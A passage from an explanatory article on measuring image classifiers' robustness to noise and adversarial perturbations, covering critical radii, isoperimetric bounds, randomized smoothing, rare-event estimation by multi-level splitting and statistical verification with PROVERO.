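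They then applied the formula, with the same constant, to the deep network VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs. They used an attack algorithm to estimate the nearest-violation distances, since no one can compute them exactly for such a network. The predictions were again accurate for every p tested. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula gives a critical radius of about 200 times the nearest-violation distance for a round ball and about 160 times for a box.

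The box's figure of 160 also gives a rough idea of how many inputs VGG-19 relies on. If the boundary were flat and its weights pointed in a random direction, the box's critical radius would be about 250 times the nearest-violation distance. If 160 is right, the network's sensitivity is less evenly spread than random weights would make it, as if the network relied equally on about a quarter of its inputs and ignored the rest. A quarter is still nearly 40,000 inputs, so image networks of this kind are very far from the one-input exception.

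A second theorem covers boundaries that are not planes, such as those of deep networks. It requires only that the boundary lie between two parallel planes, one slightly nearer to the input than the closest boundary point and one slightly farther. This condition must hold throughout all or most of the noise ball. For VGG-19, it must hold out to more than a hundred times the distance to the nearest violation, which is a strong assumption despite the name "locally approximately flat".

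The success of this test is consistent with the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, in which noise succeeded far more often than a flat boundary allows, because errors in the distance matter much less for common violations than for rare ones. If the boundary is 10% closer than assumed, a predicted fraction of 1.5% becomes 2.5%, but the 2 × 10^−29 in the first table grows by a factor of about 200,000. The flat model can therefore be accurate for fractions near 1.5% and still be useless for estimating very small ones.

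Franceschi and colleagues also tested a natural source of box-shaped noise, the rounding of pixel values when an image is stored with fewer brightness levels. The rounding errors behave roughly like uniform noise with a radius of half the gap between levels. They used the distance to the nearest violation to predict how many bits per colour value each of 8,000 ImageNet photographs would need for VGG-19 to keep its label. The predictions were good, and about three bits were enough for most images, although the pictures were visibly degraded.

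Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. For normally distributed noise with a fixed total variance of 1, the factor is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise along the direction that the classifier uses. It is √d if the noise is equal in all directions, and 1 if all the noise lies along that direction. Putting the noise on fewer pixels doesn't by itself reduce the factor, because those pixels each receive more noise but together carry a smaller part of the weights. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The critical radius for a violation fraction of 15% was mostly between ½√d and 2√d times the nearest-violation distance, as predicted, though it was sometimes higher for images with many white pixels.

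### Matching balls by length

A box of radius 0.1 and a round ball of radius 0.1 are not comparable. For MNIST's 784-pixel images, a typical sample from the box has Euclidean length 0.1 × √(784/3), or about 1.6, while one from the ball has length 0.1. A fair comparison uses radii that give samples the same typical length, so the box of radius 0.1 corresponds to a round ball of radius 1.6 and a diamond of radius 32.

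When the boundary is flat and the weights are spread over many pixels, the matched box and round ball have nearly the same violation fraction, because their samples have the same standard deviation in every direction. The ball's volume is still about 10^58 times the box's.

Matching lengths also clarifies the one-input exception. Suppose that brightening one particular pixel by 0.05 changes the label. Violations then fill 25% of the box and 19% of the matched ball, so random noise is about equally effective in both. But the worst cases differ, because the box lets that pixel change by at most 0.1 and the ball lets it change by up to 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white. The factor is larger for the ball because the ball includes extreme single-pixel changes that random samples never come near.

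*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (2023) provides some evidence that Euclidean length is the right basis for comparison. Siedel, Shao and colleagues chose noise radii for nine norms by hand, so that each would damage a standard network to a similar degree. For CIFAR images, their largest radii were 200 for the diamond, 5 for the round ball and 0.15 for the box, which correspond to typical Euclidean lengths of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.8. For TinyImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, the radii of 1,500, 20 and 0.3 correspond to lengths of 19, 20 and 19.

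Their training results also suggest that length is a good guide when the noise affects all the pixels, but not when it is concentrated in a few. A network trained on CIFAR-100 without noise had an average error rate of 53.7% over all the norms and radii. Training with diamond noise up to radius 100 reduced this to 34.1%, and training with round-ball noise up to radius 2.5, which has the same typical length, reduced it to 35.1%. Training with noise that set at most 3% of the pixel values to their minimum or maximum reduced it only to 47.3%.

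Whether the violation fraction falls with dimension also depends on the ball's shape. Sutton and colleagues warn that the length of box noise with a fixed radius grows in proportion to √d. At a radius of 0.1, the typical length is 1.6 for MNIST, 3.2 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet. Along any one direction, however, the standard deviation is 0.058 for all three datasets. A flat boundary at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 therefore gives a violation fraction of about 4% for each of them, if the boundary's weights are spread over many pixels. The fraction does fall with dimension in a round ball of fixed radius, or in a box if the smallest violating change per pixel stays fixed.

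### Keeping pixels in the valid range

Pixel values normally run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but a box around an image usually extends beyond these limits. In an MNIST digit with 627 black pixels out of 784, a random sample from the box makes about half of the black pixels negative. Only one sample in 2^627, or about 10^189, keeps all 627 at or above 0.

One common-sense remedy is to clip, replacing each invalid value with the nearest valid one. Another is to sample uniformly from the valid part of the box, so that black pixels can only become brighter. Both shift the noise away from the original image, but by different amounts.

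Suppose the box has radius 0.1 and the other 157 pixels are far enough from both limits to change by up to 0.1 in either direction. Sampling only the valid part of the box then raises each black pixel by 0.05 on average, and the sum of all pixel values by about 31. The standard deviation of the sum is only about 1, so practically every sample is brighter than the original by nearly the same amount. The samples are centred on an image with a dark grey background instead of a black one, and this fixed shift accounts for 60% of the squared length of a typical perturbation.

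The radius and shape of the ball can greatly change the violation fraction. The last column below is for a classifier whose label changes when the pixel sum rises by 20, which takes an increase of only 0.026 in each pixel.

| Treatment of invalid values | Average rise in pixel sum | Standard deviation | Violation fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them | 0 | 1.6 | below 10^−33 |
| Clip them | 16 | 1.1 | about 4 in 100,000 |
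| Sample only the valid part | 31 | 1.0 | almost 100% |

All three rows describe the same image, network and nominal radius. The example is extreme because the classifier depends on the general brightening of the background that the limits produce. If the classifier's positive and negative weights balanced over the background, the effect of this shift would largely cancel. Photographs with few fully black or white pixels are also less affected. But a violation fraction for a dataset like MNIST means little unless we know how the sampling treated these limits.

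### Curves over radius and tolerance

Plotting the violation fraction against the radius avoids the choice of a single radius and can reveal changes in how networks rank. For example, one network might have a single flat boundary at distance 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, and another might have 1,000 mutually perpendicular flat boundaries, all at distance 1.2. At radius 5, the first network has the larger violation fraction, 2 × 10^−29 against 8 × 10^−39. At radius 10 the fractions are almost equal, and at radius 20 the second network's is much larger, 35% against 0.28%. No single radius shows both that the first network has the closer violation and that the second has many more violations slightly farther out.

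Christina Göpfert, Jan Philip Göpfert and Barbara Hammer made the same case for worst-case robustness in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). They proposed "robustness curves", which show the share of test inputs at each radius that are misclassified or have a misclassified input within that distance. These curves describe how the distance to the nearest violation varies across a dataset, but contain no information about volume.

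Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that these curves cross in practice. They compared four defensive training methods on CIFAR-10, using boxes of three common sizes. At a radius of 1/255, adversarial training had the lowest error under attack, 38%, against 43% for a method that trains on a robust loss. At 4/255, adversarial training had the higher error of the two, 68% against 57%. At 8/255, it was the worst of the four, with 92% against 73% for the robust-loss method. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for only one radius.

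Changing the shape of the ball can also change which of two networks is more robust. Risse and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve along the radius axis. How much it stretches depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves can cross in one norm and not in another. Among their CIFAR-10 networks, one was more robust than another in a box of radius 2/255 but less robust in a round ball of radius 0.1, both typical choices in the literature.

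Curves over radius have since become more prominent. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats them as the main tool for evaluating robustness and estimates them with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. Attacks can miss violations, so the curves can only overstate a network's robustness. Estimating a violation fraction by sampling has no such bias, but it fails at small radii, where violations are too rare to find.

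A curve still needs a sensible range of radii. For worst-case robustness, the data limit how large the radius can be. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest distance between images with different correct labels, measured in the box norm, was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A radius of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST, but some traffic-sign boxes of that size contain a genuine image of another sign. The violation fraction would not show this, because images of another sign would fill almost none of the box.

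Each input in a dataset has its own violation fraction, so summarizing the dataset requires a second threshold. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "cumulative robustness curve" for this purpose. For each tolerance t, the curve shows the share of inputs whose violation fraction, within a box of fixed radius, is no more than t. Each radius has its own curve. At t = 0, the share would include only inputs with no violating volume around them, which is practically the worst-case requirement.

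They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten characters, using a program that generates new 28-by-28-pixel images of characters. About 95% of the characters met a tolerance of 10^−5, 86% met 10^−10 and 74% met 10^−15. A statement that the network is "95% robust" would therefore depend on the tolerance as well as the radius.

The violations were too rare to count directly, so Li and colleagues drew 200 perturbations per character and recorded how far the best wrong label's score was below the right one's. They then extrapolated with a normal curve, which was less reliable at larger radii, where the scores follow a normal curve less closely. They corrected the result using a rare-event method that takes more computation, on up to 60 characters.

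Another option is to fix the tolerance and report the radius at which the violation fraction first reaches it, which is the critical radius of Franceschi and colleagues. For the flat boundary in the first table, the critical radius is about 24 at a tolerance of 1% and about 12 at a tolerance of one in a million. These numbers are much more manageable than violation fractions. If the boundary is twice as far away, both radii double, whereas the violation fraction at a fixed radius might change by a factor of a thousand or of 10^100.

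## What does the fraction say about the nearest violation?

If violations fill a noticeable share of a ball centred on an input, at least one of them must lie close to that input for many image networks, although not for every conceivable one. In high dimensions, a tiny share doesn't rule out a nearby violation unless we know something more about the network.

Most of the theorems concern Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. In d dimensions, nearly all of this noise has length close to σ√d. For a flat decision boundary, the probability that Gaussian noise causes a violation is nearly equal to the violation fraction of a round ball with radius σ√d.

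### From a sizeable fraction to a nearby violation

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance a from the input. Noise causes a violation when its component towards the boundary exceeds a. The probability of this is μ = Φ(−a/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Solving for the distance gives

a = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If 1% of noisy inputs are violations, the boundary is at 2.33σ.

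The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same formula without any assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a noisy input is a violation with probability μ, the share of noisy inputs within distance ε of a violation is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). This bound reaches one half at ε = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of noisy inputs have a violation within that distance. When μ is 1%, the distance is again 2.33σ. At CIFAR-10 size the noise is about 55σ long, so a typical noisy image is at least about 24 times closer to a violation than to the original image.

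For a given fraction of violations, a half-space keeps noisy inputs as far from them as possible. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare the problem to enclosing a field of fixed area with as little fence as possible, where the best shape is a circle. With Gaussian noise, probability takes the place of area, and the best shape is a half-space. Expanding a set to include every point within a small distance adds more probability if the set has more surface where noise is common. A half-space has one flat face. Splitting the same 1% between two opposite half-spaces adds a second face, and bending the face into a sphere also brings more noisy inputs close to it.

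The table compares four sets of violations, each with a probability of 1%, at CIFAR-10 size.

| Where the violations are | Median noisy input to nearest violation | Clean input to nearest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond one plane | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Beyond two opposite planes | 1.90σ | 2.58σ |
| Outside a large ball around the clean input | 1.64σ | 57σ |
| Inside a ball around the clean input | 1.64σ | 0 |

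The theorem limits only the middle column, not the distance from the clean input, which is what an attacker cares about. In the third row, violations occur only where the noise is unusually long. A typical noisy input is still very close to a violation, but the clean input is about 25 times farther from one than it would be with a flat boundary. Without an assumption about the shape of the violating region, a violation probability of 1% proves only that some violation lies within 57σ of the clean input, and finding a single violation by random sampling proves almost as much.

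A similar inequality holds for uniform sampling from a box. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves it for a cube with sides of length 1. Rescaled to a box of radius r, the result implies that at least half of the box lies within a Euclidean distance of −0.80r · Φ⁻¹(μ) of a violation. This distance is 1.86r for a violation fraction of 1% and 3.8r for one in a million. Neither figure depends on the dimension, whereas the typical distance from the centre of the box grows with dimension and reaches 32r at CIFAR-10 size. The cube has no single extreme shape like the half-space, because the extreme shape depends on the volume and the distance.

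The result is of little use when distance means the largest change to any one pixel, because the limit is still 1.86r and no two points of the box are more than 2r apart. A much better limit is impossible. If the label changes only when one particular pixel rises by more than 0.98r, the violation fraction is 1%, and that pixel must change by almost r to turn a typical sample into a violation.

### Flat boundaries in image networks

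Whether a large fraction of violating inputs implies a violation near the clean input depends on the shape of a trained network's decision boundary. The 2016 paper *Robustness of classifiers* extended the theory of random noise from flat boundaries to curved ones. Ford and colleagues later tested the flat-boundary formula on trained networks and argued that adversarial examples are unsurprising given how often networks misclassify noisy inputs.

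Their example is a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of images with noise of σ = 0.1. The formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, less than that distance. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, its length is 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the error.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps while staying within a set distance of the image. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary, noise-based and adversarial training, and ImageNet networks with and without training on noise. Most results lay close to the line that the flat formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther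 away than predicted.

As with other attacks, the search may have missed closer errors. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The frequency of one kind of error can therefore be a good guide to the distance of the nearest error of that kind but a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error overall.

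Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric inequality. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this median was close to the largest that the inequality allows for the network's error rate. The errors could therefore be much farther from typical noisy images only if there were fewer of them. With noise of σ = 0.6, a median distance of more than 5 requires an error rate below about 4 in 10^17, but an ImageNet network that they trained on noise of this strength mislabelled 40% of noisy test images.

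MNIST was an exception. An adversarially trained network was more robust than an ordinary one to small changes in each pixel, but it labelled only 78% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its inputs, treating each pixel as roughly black or white. Thresholding removes small changes but lets larger ones through, so the boundary is far from flat.

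Later work has narrowed the conclusions we can draw from these results. Ford and colleagues reported that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves robustness to attacks, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that noise training left most images open to attack. The two findings are compatible, because noise training can push errors somewhat farther away without removing them. The flat formula was also tested at an error rate of 1%, which is an easy test because the formula is far more reliable there than at tiny fractions.

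Nearby violations can also have sources other than errors in noise. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives limits on robustness that apply even to a classifier with no ordinary test errors. If inputs from two classes lie close enough together, an attacker can move both to the same point, and any label for that point is wrong for one of them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples also exist in several kinds of untrained convolutional networks with random weights, using an isoperimetric inequality for the set of all rotations of a d-dimensional space.

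### Two concentric spheres

The gap between noisy and clean inputs disappears if the clean inputs are themselves random points. Gilmer and colleagues studied such a case with networks that had to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They drew test inputs uniformly from the two spheres, so a theorem about typical random points also applied to typical test inputs.

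They proved that, for any classifier, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, where μ is now the error rate. For a given error rate, the average distance is largest when the errors form a cap cut off by a plane. In 500 dimensions, the average distance is at most about 0.10 if the error rate is 1%, and about 0.23 if it is one in 10 million.

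Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also showed that no equally strict limit applies to MNIST, whose images vary much more in some directions than in others. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.6 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In principle, a network could therefore keep its errors about five times farther away without making fewer of them.

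### From a tiny fraction to no nearby violation

The spheres also show that we can conclude little from a tiny violation fraction. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so we can tell from its coefficients exactly where it fails. It made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was about 10^−20. Yet the ellipsoid was wrong along 325 of its 500 axes, each of which led to errors on one of the spheres.

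We can use volume to rule out violations only if we know that each one is surrounded by others, which a Lipschitz bound guarantees. Let the margin be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, so that a violation is an input with a negative margin. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at some input is −m, it stays negative at every input less than m/L away. A violation of depth m is therefore the centre of a ball of violations with radius ρ = m/L.

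If a ball of violating inputs with radius ρ lies entirely inside a region of the same shape with radius r, it fills a share (ρ/r)^d of the region. If the fraction of violating inputs is below this value, the region contains no such ball. To rule out a ball with half the region's radius, the fraction must be below 2^−d.

| Number of inputs | Fraction needed to exclude a ball of radius r/2 | Largest ball possible at a fraction of one in a million |
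|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.06r |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.25r |
| 50 | 10^−15 | 0.76r |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10^−236 | 0.98r |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10^−925 | 0.996r |

With five inputs, 95 random samples without a violation are enough to exclude the half-radius ball with 95% confidence. With MNIST's 784 inputs, the same conclusion would take about 3 × 10^236 samples.

These figures need a correction for violations near the surface of the region, because part of the ball around each one lies outside the region. At the corner of a box, only half of the smaller box's width lies inside the region in each coordinate, so the required fraction falls from 2^−d to 4^−d. That is 0.1% with five inputs, which takes about 3,100 samples, and 10^−472 at MNIST size. The correction is much smaller for a round region, where the required fraction at MNIST size is about 10^−248. No correction is needed if the claim covers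 only violations within r/2 of the centre, since their balls fit inside the region.

*Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) contains a general version of this argument, for optimization problems in which random samples stand in for infinitely many constraints. It uses a function h, called a uniform level-set bound, to convert a probability of violation into a limit on the worst violation. For a Lipschitz margin, ignoring the correction at the surface, h(μ) = L · r · μ^(1/d). The d-th root makes this limit weak in high dimensions. For inputs the size of MNIST images (d = 784), reducing the violation fraction from 1% to one in a million lowers the limit only from 99.4% to 98.3% of L · r.

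The Lipschitz argument is pessimistic because it allows the violations to form a single isolated pocket. If we assume a flat boundary, a small fraction does put a modest lower limit on the distance to the nearest violation. A million random samples without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the violation fraction is below 3 in a million. At CIFAR-10 size, a flat boundary must then be at least 8% of the ball's radius from its center. A billion samples without a violation would raise this to only about 10%.

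Shallow violations are also a problem in any dimension, because a violation with depth near zero may have almost no violating volume around it. The argument also requires a value for L. For large networks, the available upper bounds on L are very loose, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and a loose bound makes the guaranteed ball even smaller.

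### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty with randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from the original network. To label an input, the new classifier runs the network on many copies of it, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. This method turns a probability under noise into a worst-case guarantee.

If the network gives the most common label with probability p, which must be above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every change of Euclidean length below

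R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies receive the same label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, no change shorter than 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16 can alter the smoothed label.

The proof considers the network that would do worst on a shifted input, among all those that produce the label with probability p around the original input. That network again has a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift. For this network, shifting the input by a distance s lowers the probability of the label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 91% after a shift of 0.5, to 63% after a shift of 1 and to 50% after a shift of 1.16. Beyond that, another label could win the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger guarantee is possible if these probabilities are all we know about the network.

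Smoothing thus supplies the Lipschitz bound that the original network lacks. For any network and any input dimension, the quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ when the input moves by one unit.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. It would still hold if the original network mislabeled the clean image and everything within a distance of 1 from it. On a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, so it practically never lands within that distance, and p could still be 99%. The guaranteed radius of 1.16 is less than a hundredth of the length of the noise.

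Such strong noise makes images harder to recognize, and smoothing costs accuracy even after the network has trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Guaranteed radius | σ | Images labelled correctly with this guarantee | Images labelled correctly, with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
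| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels out of 255 each. Because sampling can only estimate p, the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds. Even if every copy receives the same label, that many samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ. Ten times as many would raise the limit to about 4.4σ.

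A violation fraction from uniform sampling gives a much weaker guarantee than one from Gaussian noise, even for a smoothed classifier. If we shift a round ball, part of it moves outside the original ball, where the network might fail on every input. Half of the volume is outside after a shift of about 1.35r/√d, which is 2.4% of the radius at CIFAR-10 size. The guarantee cannot extend beyond this shift, however small the violation fraction is. Gaussian noise has no such limit because it has no edge, so noise around the original input can reach anywhere that noise around the shifted input can.

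### Measuring the distances directly

The alternative is to measure each input's distance to its nearest violation and report how these distances vary across a dataset. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this with worst-case verification in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they used a verifier to check whether a box of some radius contained any violation, then tried larger or smaller boxes depending on the result. This narrows the distance to a small interval and proves that no violation is closer than the interval's lower end. The earlier robustness curves of Göpfert and colleagues describe the same kind of variation, but estimates based on attacks don't provide such proofs.

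Bosman and colleagues studied 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. The average distance from an image to its nearest violation ranged from about 0.03 to 0.07 across networks. As with other robustness curves, the ranking of the networks depended on the radius. One network had no violations within 0.012 of any training image it classified correctly, while another was safe at this radius for only 93% of its images. At a radius of 0.04, the first was safe for 49% and the second for 66%.

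For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. With such a distribution, one could predict how many new images would have a violation within a given radius, but not which ones. The evidence for this exact shape is limited, however. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 400 images for five of the networks, the distances no longer passed the statistical test for a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution either.

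The main obstacle is computation. The MNIST experiments took about three and a half hours of processor time per image. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the verifier could not answer a single query for 62% of the test images. The measurements also exclude images that the network already misclassifies, which make up about a quarter of the test images for the least accurate MNIST network.

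Like robustness curves, these distances don't show how common violations are. The one-pixel classifier described earlier has its nearest violation at 0.05, and violations fill 25% of a box of radius 0.1. A linear MNIST classifier that depends equally on all 784 pixels can have its nearest violation at the same distance, but violations then fill less than 10^−139 of the box.

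## What have volume measurements on image networks found?

Ten billion random samples are too few to distinguish a violation fraction of 10^−12 from zero, and the fraction around images is often far smaller. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) made the strongest case for the violation fraction by measuring it at these tiny values. They used multi-level splitting, a rare-event method that dates to a 1951 paper on particle transmission.

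### Multi-level splitting

A one-in-a-million event is hard to sample. But if we can break it into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened, every stage is easy to sample. Multiplying the six chances gives one in a million.

For a classifier, the margin by which the correct label leads supplies the stages, and a violation is an input whose margin has fallen to zero or below. With the settings that Webb and colleagues used most, the method works as follows:

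1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and compute the margin of each.
2. Find the level that a tenth of these margins fall below.
3. Discard the other 9,000 inputs, and refill the set by copying the survivors at random.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or lifts the margin above the level. This spreads the copies over the whole part of the region below the level.
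5. Return to step 2 with the new set, and stop when the level reaches zero.

Each completed round multiplies the estimate by one tenth, and the last set multiplies it by the share of its inputs that are violations. In the earlier example of a flat boundary near a CIFAR-10 image, the violation fraction at radius 5 was 2 × 10^−29. Splitting would need 28 full rounds, after which about 20% of the last set would be violations. That takes roughly 300 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would take 5 × 10^28.

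If the region contains no violations, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues set a floor and report a fraction of zero once the running estimate drops below it. A positive result is more certain because it comes with violating inputs, which prove that the property fails.

### Checks against known answers

The best test of splitting used a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars on given paths will collide. Worst-case verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network have violations and 328 do not. Webb and colleagues ran splitting on all 500, and it classified every one correctly. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property found no violations for eight of the 172. The fraction of violating inputs for each of those eight is probably below 3 in 10 billion, since a larger fraction would have produced at least one violation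 with at least 95% probability. Splitting took about 3 seconds per property, and plain sampling took about 3 minutes.

No verifier could compute the true fraction of violating inputs for the image networks. Webb and colleagues estimated it in boxes around ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. They also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, on a larger network with about two million parameters. The estimated fraction fell smoothly as the radius shrank. At the larger radii it matched the estimate from plain sampling, which used 5 billion inputs for the small networks and 5 million for the large one.

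At smaller radii, plain sampling finds no violating inputs, so the evidence there is indirect. Thirty repeated runs gave very similar estimates, and these stabilized as the number of random steps per round increased. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST for similar accuracy.

Agreement between runs shows that the method is precise, but all the runs could miss the same violations. Splitting keeps the inputs with the lowest margins, so it finds violations when the margin falls gradually toward them. If a small pocket of violations sat among inputs with high margins, the first few rounds would discard every sample near it, and later rounds would concentrate elsewhere. The result on the collision network is reassuring about this, but that network has only six input dimensions, which leave much less room for hidden pockets than 784.

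### A network during robust training

Webb and colleagues also tracked the violation fraction while a network learned to resist attacks. They trained a convolutional MNIST network normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method, which minimizes a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss in a box. The box radius grew from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 passes of this second stage.

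One experiment measured the fraction of violating inputs around 50 test images at three radii, with a floor of e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109. At radius 0.1, the network was already robust for most images before robust training began. At 0.2, the fraction fell as training went on. At 0.3, it started to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

This is good evidence that the measure is informative. The Wong–Kolter method can also certify individual images, but it ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 it kept running out until the 32nd pass. Even where it worked, it could only certify an image or fail to. The fraction showed a loss of robustness that certificates at 0.1 would not have shown.

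This divergence is unsurprising, because the box of radius 0.1 in which the network was trained to be robust fills only 10^−374 of the volume of the box of radius 0.3. Practically no sample from the larger box falls in the smaller one.

An image at this floor can still have violations nearby. If the decision boundary is flat and depends equally on all 784 pixels, the fraction of violating inputs falls to e^−250 when the nearest violation is at about 44% of the box radius. In a box of radius 0.1, an attack that changed every pixel by 0.045 could therefore succeed on such an image. Webb and colleagues note that the share of images at the floor is an upper limit on the share that are truly robust, and this calculation suggests that the true share may be well below that limit.

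### Testing the fraction against a threshold

Splitting estimates the violation fraction with no guarantee about the error. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) asked whether the fraction is below a chosen threshold, a simpler question that allows such a guarantee.

Their tool, PROVERO, takes a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns "yes" if the fraction of violating inputs is at most θ and "no" if the fraction is above θ + η. Between those two values, either answer is acceptable. A "yes" with θ and η both set to 0.001 therefore supports the claim that the fraction is at most 0.002.

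PROVERO first tests whether the fraction is far above or below the threshold, and stops if the samples show that it is. Otherwise, it tests progressively narrower intervals around the threshold. It divides the permitted error probability δ among these tests so that the chance of any mistake stays below δ. With η = 0.001 and δ = 1%, it needs 4,246 samples when the threshold is 0.1 and the true fraction is 0.3. Estimating the fraction to within η/2 and comparing it with the threshold would require 55 million samples under the standard bound, however far the fraction is from the threshold.

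PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image on MNIST networks and 640,000 to 750,000 on ImageNet networks, reductions by factors of 687 and 74 respectively. When violations are extremely rare, fewer samples are enough. If 2,300 samples contain no violation, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the fraction of violating inputs is below 0.002.

PROVERO needs no access to a network's internals, and it ran on ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units, where the worst-case verifier ERAN timed out. But some of its results are not very informative. The largest Euclidean radius in the ImageNet scaling test was 14/255, or 0.055. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a random perturbation of that length changes a typical value by about 0.04 of one brightness level. That is much less than the rounding error in storing the image, so almost any network would pass.

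The same applies to a CIFAR-10 network with PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and guarantees a radius for each image. Baluta and colleagues showed that violations fill less than about 1–2% of a ball five times as wide as the guaranteed one. But even if a flat boundary lay exactly at the guaranteed distance, violations would not fill 1% of the ball until it was about 24 times as wide.

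### Agreement with attacks

Using PROVERO, Baluta and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.001 and searched for the largest radius at which an image still passes. They call this radius the image's "adversarial hardness". It is a version of the critical radius described earlier, measured with a statistical guarantee.

They compared hardness with the distance of the shortest successful attack on the same image, using projected gradient descent (PGD) for boxes and an attack by Carlini and Wagner for round balls. They tested 38 networks, 33 trained on MNIST and five on ImageNet, with 25 images for each network. Within a network, the correlation between hardness and attack distance averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Random sampling thus ranks the images in a fairly similar order to an attack that has full knowledge of the network.

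The correlations differ greatly between kinds of network, which the averages don't show. The table groups the individual correlations from Baluta and colleagues by how the networks were trained. Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove.

| Networks | Number | Mean correlation, PGD | Mean correlation, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 16 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
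| MNIST, adversarial training | 13 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, certified training | 4 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

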